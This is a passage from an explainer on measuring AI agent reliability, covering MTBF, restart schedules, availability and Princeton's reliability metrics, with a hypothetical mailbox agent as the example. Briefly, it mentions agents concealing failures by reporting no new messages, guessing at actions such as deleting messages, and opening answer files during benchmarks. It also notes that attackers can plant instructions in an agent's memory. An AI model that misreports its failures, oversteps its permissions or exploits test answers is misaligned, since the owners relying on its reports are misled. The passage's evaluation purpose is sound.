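| 400 hours | 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 700 hours | 2 | 1/2 | 1.17 |
| 900 hours | 2 | 1/2 | 1.67 |

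Unlike in the Kaplan–Meier calculation, Agent A stays in the count after its first failure because it returns to service. The owner can expect about 1.67 failures per agent, on average, in the first 1,000 hours. Four failures are too few to say whether the line is really becoming steeper.

The **power-law process** models a trend in the failure rate by assuming that the expected number of failures by time *t* is (*t*/*θ*)^*β*, where *θ* sets the time scale. The failure rate rises if *β* is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1 and falls if it is below 1. *β* resembles the Weibull shape *k*, but *k* describes how the risk changes within a run, while *β* describes how the failure rate changes over the whole period of service, including restarts.

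For a watch of fixed length, the estimate is *β* = *n*/Σ ln(*T*/*t*ᵢ). For the agent with six failures, it is about 3.7, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.2. The estimated failure rate at the end of the watch is *nβ*/*T*, or one failure every 45 hours. The 45 hours is shorter than the 63-hour MTBF for the last quarter because, in the model, the rate was still rising.

If the trend continued, there would be about 2.5 failures in the next 100 hours, compared with 0.6 based on the overall MTBF. But the wide interval for *β* makes the higher forecast very uncertain, and a formula fitted to past failures can't show whether their cause will continue. If the failures came from a series of changes to the login page that has now ended, the rate might return to its earlier level.

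Before combining data from several agents, the tester should check whether the agents share the same trend. ReliaSoft's *Hypothesis Tests* describes a test of whether *β* is similar across systems. Agents that watch different mailboxes might have different trends, especially if one receives far more messages and fills its notes sooner.

### When scheduled restarts help

Planned restarts reduce failures if the hazard rises during a run and increase them if it falls, as in the earlier example of restarts every 100 hours. More frequent restarts strengthen both effects. With the Weibull agents, daily restarts would reduce the rising-hazard agent's failures from 9.4 to 1.7 per 1,000 hours but increase the falling-hazard agent's from 2.4 to 15. The figures for daily restarts assume that every restart makes the agent as good as new.

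The best interval also depends on what restarts cost. Let *c*ₚ be the cost of a planned restart, *c*_f the cost of a failure and *τ* the time between planned restarts. The average cost per hour is:

[*c*ₚ*S*(*τ*) + *c*_f(1 − *S*(*τ*))] / restricted mean survival time to *τ*

If a failure costs 20 times as much as a planned restart, the cheapest schedule for the rising-hazard agent is a restart about every 28 hours, which costs roughly 60% less than waiting for failures. For an agent with a constant or falling hazard, it is cheapest not to schedule restarts.

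#### Restarts that keep the agent's memory

Many restarts leave the agent's notes in place. Ding and colleagues describe several ways stored information can cause later failures. It can become outdated, an attacker can plant false instructions that take effect long afterwards, or a summary can leave out a name or date the agent will need. Clearing the current conversation fixes none of these. They also found that undoing changes to an agent's stored information was the rarest capability in the research they surveyed.

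Suppose a mailbox agent with empty notes has a failure rate of 0.5 per 1,000 hours, and the rate rises by another 0.5 for every 100 hours that notes accumulate. If the owner restarts the agent each week and clears its notes, the rate averages about 0.9 per 1,000 hours, for an MTBF of roughly 1,100 hours. If the restarts keep the notes, the rate reaches 5.5 per 1,000 hours after six weeks, however often the owner restarts the agent. The rate would look fairly constant within each run, but a trend test across restarts could reveal the increase.

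Emptying the notes can also remove useful information, such as which clients matter and which deadlines the agent has already reported. A new copy would have to learn this again and might make more mistakes at first. A reasonable compromise is for a person to review the notes and keep only the entries that are correct and still useful.

Returning the agent to an earlier saved state might avoid losing all its notes, but the owner would have to know how far back to go. Wang and colleagues found that the original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through a failed run, long before the failure became visible, so a copy saved the day before a mailbox agent failed could already contain the mistake. They also cite research showing that restored agents can repeat completed actions, including payments, so a restored mailbox agent might send a client the same reply twice.

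### Restarting an agent that seems to be in trouble

An owner could wait to restart an agent until a warning suggests that it is about to fail. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that an accurate warning isn't enough, because the restart also has to improve the agent's chance of avoiding failure.

Suppose half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and a warning system detects 90% of those that would fail while wrongly flagging 10% of those that would succeed. If *p* is the chance that a restarted run succeeds, restarting every flagged run changes the overall success rate by:

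0.5 × 0.9 × *p* − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5*p* − 0.05

With the same warning system, restarts would lower the success rate by five percentage points if restarted runs never succeeded, but raise it by 35 points if 80% of them did. For a mailbox agent, success could mean lasting another week without an unrecoverable error. If a changed login page causes the failures, a restarted agent will fail too, so restarts won't help even if the warnings are perfect.

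Jain and Vedam studied 194 runs by coding agents on 19 problems from one software project. They first ran GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on seven problems, with five runs per model on each problem and up to 30 model calls per run. They then used these records to calculate what would have happened if each unfinished run had restarted after 16 calls, within the same total budget.

With restarts, the calculated success rate rose by 2.29 percentage points for Luna and fell by 42.29 points for DeepSeek. DeepSeek usually needed more than 16 calls to solve a problem, so the restarts cut off runs that would have succeeded. Luna's gain came from one unfinished run on one problem. The gain did not reappear in 60 runs on 12 new problems, and the estimated effect over all 19 problems was a loss of 0.21 points.

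They also compared restarting with continuing at six points during the runs. None of the 103 comparisons with an unfinished run met their standard for showing that either choice was better. They could have missed real differences, because there were only five runs for each problem and model, and the standard was deliberately strict to account for the many comparisons.

A live experiment tested a partial restart on four difficult problems. After three invalid responses in a row, the restart cleared the agent's conversation but kept its edited files. None of the 20 runs with this treatment succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost was 57% higher. The treatment stopped runs from ending with a format error, but they used up their remaining calls instead. A similar restart might let a mailbox agent resume its reports without correcting the notes that made them wrong.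 However, with so few successes, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Restarting after a confirmed failure looked more useful. On the same difficult problems, with a budget of 60 calls, the calculated success rate was 5% for a single run and 9% if a run that ended in an error could restart with the remaining calls. Also restarting runs that were still working after 30 calls did not improve the rate further.

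The study can't show when to restart a monitoring agent, because its hazard rate is the chance of solving a problem at the next call. A fall in that rate favors a restart, but a fall in the rate of failure favors leaving the agent running. The study also didn't test a system that learns to recognize warning signs. An owner with many mailbox agents could test a warning sign by restarting a random half of the agents that show it, then comparing how long the two halves last.

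## What to report beside the number and how to judge a claim

A mailbox agent that logs in once and then does nothing will probably never crash. If a tester counts only crashes as failures, ten copies of this agent could each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and the 95% lower limit on their MTBF would be about 3,300 hours. More copies would raise the limit.

Counting wrong behavior as well as crashes reveals the do-nothing agent only when there is something for it to miss. In the earlier example, the mailbox received 90 reportable messages in 6,000 hours, or about one every 67 hours. Until the first one arrived, the do-nothing agent would look perfect, just as it would pass every no-operation task. An agent that does some of its job can be harder to judge, because it may have a high MTBF and still be slow, expensive or often wrong.

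### How an agent can gain MTBF and lose something else

A developer can raise the MTBF by giving the agent less to do. Suppose three of the six unrecoverable errors in those 6,000 hours happened while the agent was opening attachments. If the developer tells the agent to ignore attachments, three failures remain and the MTBF doubles to 2,000 hours. But if 18 of the 90 deadlines appear only in attachments, the owner will never hear about them. The tester should therefore count an event as missed if the owner wanted to know about it and the agent didn't report it, even if the agent's instructions excluded it.

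An agent that forwards every message misses nothing, but at 200 messages a day, it would send the owner 49,910 useless reports over the 250 days. Even a much lower false alarm rate can be a nuisance because deadlines are rare. If an agent reports all 90 deadlines and wrongly reports 1% of the other messages, it will send about 499 false alarms, and only 15% of its reports will be real.

Waking the agent less often also raises its MTBF. At the failure rates in the earlier example, waking it every four hours instead of every 30 minutes would raise its MTBF from 1,000 to about 2,100 hours, but a new message would wait two hours on average instead of 15 minutes. It is best to report the slowest 5% of reaction times along with the median, since a few very late reactions could cause most of the damage.

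Spending more can also raise the MTBF. Suppose the agent costs $80 per 1,000 hours, and adding a second model to check its work doubles the cost but raises the MTBF from 1,000 to 1,500 hours. Over 3,000 hours, the owner pays an extra $240 and has, on average, two failures instead of three. The second model is worth adding only if a failure costs the owner more than $240.

The most worrying trade-off is that an agent can have a higher MTBF while doing more harm. If an agent doesn't know whether it may delete a message, it can stop until a person helps, or it can guess. Stopping counts as an unrecoverable error unless the agent's instructions allow it to ask for help. A wrong guess may not count if the agent then carries on correctly, so an agent that guesses can have a higher MTBF than one that stops. To prevent this, the owner can list the actions that always count as failures, and the tester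 can report how much harm each failure did.

### Availability and the time to discover a failure

**Availability** is the share of time that a service is working. Suppose an agent goes through *n* cycles of working, failing and returning to service. It works for about *n* × MTBF hours and is down for about *n* × (*D* + *R*) hours, where *D* is the mean time to discover a failure and *R* is the mean time to repair it. Dividing the working time by the total time cancels *n*:

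Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + *D* + *R*)

All three times have to be in calendar hours, and the MTBF must exclude downtime, or the formula will count downtime twice. The table uses an MTBF of 1,000 hours and a two-hour repair. The last column assumes one deadline every 67 hours.

| Mean time to discover a failure | Availability | Downtime per year | Deadlines that arrive during each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
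| 1 hour | 99.7% | 26 hours | 0.05 |
| 12 hours (one planted event a day) | 98.6% | 121 hours | 0.2 |
| 84 hours (one planted event a week) | 92.1% | 694 hours | 1.3 |
| 100 hours | 90.7% | 811 hours | 1.5 |

With a discovery time of 100 hours, halving the repair time would raise availability only from 90.7% to 90.8%. To reach 99.7% without finding failures sooner, the agent would need an MTBF of 34,000 hours. Improving the checks would probably take much less effort than raising MTBF that far.

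Long discovery times are realistic. In the personal assistant that Wu studied, discovery delays ranged from 13 hours to 60 days, which would put availability between 98.5% and 41%. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* points out that people who rely on a workplace agent may have no access to its logs or permission history, so they may discover a failure only when it is too late to recover. The mailbox owner, for example, could discover one after a contract deadline has passed.

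*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* excludes availability on the grounds that it depends on the infrastructure that runs the agent, not on the agent's behavior. This is reasonable for comparing models on short tasks, but discovery time depends partly on the monitoring agent's behavior. An agent that can't open a mailbox can reveal the failure immediately by telling its owner, or conceal it by reporting no new messages.

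### Princeton's twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a team at Princeton University, separates reliability from average success. It divides reliability into four dimensions, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
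| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm could result? | Compliance, harm severity |

A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

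The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the team used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest. The agents attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, made tools fail with 20% probability, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

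Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool faults well, but some did much worse when given merely reworded instructions. Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

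In November 2026, Princeton's online *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covered 15 agents. Its newest models were from April and May, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

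The tracker also shows how much a formula can affect scores. For a task with success rate *p*, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36 and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. A mistake in the preprint's formula gave both a score of zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores of 0.30 to 0.75 when they announced the preprint in *New Paper*, and the current tracker lists scores of 0.55 to 0.87. Some of the difference comes from newer models, but the correction could only have raised scores.

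Even with the right formula, an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. An agent that does nothing would get the same score and would be unlikely to break any rules. The metrics are therefore useful only alongside accuracy, and the Princeton team recommends reporting them together.

#### Whether MTBF makes sense for agents at all

The Princeton team argues that classical measures such as MTBF don't transfer directly to AI agents. To use them, engineers need an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of demands on the system and fixed operating conditions. These are hard to establish for an AI agent because it can reach the right outcome in an unsafe way, it can encounter web pages and requests that nobody anticipated, and its software and users keep changing.

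This is a strong argument against quoting an MTBF for a model, such as "GPT-5.5 has an MTBF of 1,000 hours." It is a weaker argument against quoting one for a single agent that watches one kind of mailbox, with written rules for failures and a frozen model version. The mix of messages can still change, so the figure applies only to conditions similar to those in the test.

The Princeton scores can't replace an MTBF either, because the team limited each GAIA task to ten minutes and each τ-bench task to five. They leave it to future research to define survival for an agent that works for hours or days.

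#### How the study scores severity

To measure safety, the team had GPT-4o read the record of each task and look for broken rules, such as an incorrect refund or a skipped identity check. It gave each error a severity from 0 to 10, which the team converted to a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A task's weight is that of its worst violation. The safety score is:

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those tasks)

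The team treats safety as a separate requirement and leaves the safety score out of the overall reliability average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

The safety score can also hide severe violations. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a safety score of 0.96, based on violations in 6.4% of tasks with an average weight of 0.6. Most owners would probably prefer an agent that broke a rule in about 15% of tasks but always in the mildest way, yet it would get the same score. The weights are debatable because the instructions to GPT-4o describe an error of 3.5 to 5.5 as medium, but the formula gives it the lowest weight.

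When a monitoring agent has failed only a few times, a list of the failures is more informative than a score. The tester can say, for example, that five failures stopped the reports and one deleted messages. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes an automatic way to sort larger numbers of failures by severity. It adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method from safety-critical industries, so that analysts don't spend as much time on trivial anomalies as on critical ones.

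### Several measures or one headline number

Averages can make very different agents look alike. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists two agents with the same overall reliability, 0.82, but accuracies of 76.2% and 25.7%. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* gives the example of a system with 87% mean accuracy that handles routine tasks well but fails unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk. Reliability can also differ by type of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench.

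Separate measures can even give opposite results. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, although they had expected to save time. A tester who measured only what the tools could do would have missed this slowdown.

The argument for a single number is mostly practical. People remember it, it makes ranking easy, and it gives developers a clear target. Rabanser and colleagues plan to publish a "reliability index", hoping it will encourage work on the problem. A long list of measures also lets a seller advertise whichever one looks best. If a seller compares two equally good agents on five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant difference by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will.

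A good compromise is to use MTBF as the headline measure and set limits on everything else before the test. An owner might require that the agent miss no more than 3% of deadlines, send no more than one false alarm a day, report 95% of deadlines within an hour and never delete a message. The agents that meet these limits are then ranked by MTBF. The do-nothing agent would be excluded because it misses every deadline. Setting the limits takes judgment, but a weighted average requires similar judgments and makes them harder to see.

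### Testing a claim of 10,000 hours

Suppose a company advertises a mailbox agent with an "MTBF of 10,000 hours", or almost 14 months. In its test, 500 copies each ran for 20 hours, and one failed. The arithmetic is correct, since 500 × 20 / 1 = 10,000.

The test provides good evidence about the first 20 hours. Of the 500 copies, 499 lasted that long, so the company can be 95% confident that at least 99% of similar copies would do the same. This conclusion assumes that the copies are independent, but not that the hazard is constant.

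The test is very weak evidence for a mean of 10,000 hours. Even with a constant hazard, the chi-square interval for one failure runs from about 1,800 to 395,000 hours. If the hazard changes over time, the true mean could be almost anything. The table shows three agents with Weibull hazards, each expected to have one failure in this test.

| Hazard rate during a run | Mean time to failure | Chance of lasting thirty days |
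|---|---|---|
| Rises (*k* = 2) | About 400 hours | 7% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | About 10,000 hours | 93% |
| Falls (*k* = 0.5) | About 10 million hours | 99% |

No copy reached its 21st hour, so the company has no data to distinguish these agents. If every copy broke on day 10 because its notes had become too long, the mean would be about 237 hours and the test would have given the same result. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* advises companies to plan for worse performance than a constant rate implies. The evidence that hazards rise is mixed, but the advice is sensible when the longest run is so short.

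The agents may also have had very little to do. At the earlier rate of one deadline every 67 hours, about 370 of the 500 copies would have received no deadlines, and an agent that did nothing would have passed those runs. A buyer should ask whether the company planted any events and whether anyone checked that the 499 surviving copies were still working correctly. The buyer should also ask whether the agents could look up the answers. When the Princeton team audited its GAIA tests, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers and that some visited websites that had copied them.

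The company could have used almost the same number of hours to run 14 copies for thirty days each. If one failed, the company could be 95% confident only that at least 70% of copies would last a month. That figure is less impressive than 99%, but it is much closer to what the buyer wants to know.

### A reporting template

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) notes that "reliability" has no standard definition and that its meaning varies between industries, so a report should begin by stating what the tester counted as an error. According to Khanal and colleagues, aerospace and software engineers define reliability for a required function, under stated conditions and over a specified period, none of which an MTBF gives on its own.

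The template below describes an invented test of ten copies of the mailbox agent. The test was planned to last 1,200 hours (50 days), and the owner restarted any copy that failed.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Job | Report every message that mentions a contract deadline within one hour |
| Error definition | The agent stops or does its job wrongly, and either does not recover within 24 hours or needs a person to repair it sooner. Deleting a message always counts |
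| Clock | Calendar time, including sleep but excluding downtime |
| Exposure | 11,372 hours on live mailboxes |
| Unrecoverable errors | 8 |
| MTBF | 1,422 hours |
| 95% interval | 721 to 3,292 hours, assuming a constant hazard and independent failures |
| Longest run | 1,200 hours |
| Right-censored runs | Nine reached the planned end. The owner switched off one at 700 hours because its reports seemed vague |
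| MTBF if that stop was a failure | 1,264 hours |
| Trend test | Pooled military handbook test, *p* = 0.88 |
| MTBF by age of run | 1,667 hours before age 300 hours (three failures), 1,274 hours after (five failures) |
| Version | Same dated model, wrapper and instructions throughout, with empty notes after every restart |
| Isolated misses | 13 of 640 deadlines, including planted ones (2%) |
| False alarms | 0.4 per copy per day |
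| Reaction time | Median 17 minutes, with 95% within 31 minutes |
| Running cost | $80 per 1,000 hours |
| Severity | Seven failures stopped the reports, and one deleted messages that had no backup |
| Discovery and repair | 14 hours and 2 hours on average, for an availability of 98.9% |

The agent meets the earlier example's limits on misses, false alarms and reaction time, but it violates the ban on deleting messages. An owner with that rule should reject it, whatever its MTBF.

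An owner who can restore deleted messages from a backup might still accept it. With one copy, that owner should plan for about six repairs a year, although the interval runs from about three to twelve. The trend test found no sign that failures were becoming more or less frequent, but with only eight failures it could easily have missed a change.

The yearly forecast also assumes that the owner will restart the agent with empty notes at least every 50 days, because no copy in the test ran longer than that. A report on the 10,000-hour claim would list 20 hours as the longest run.
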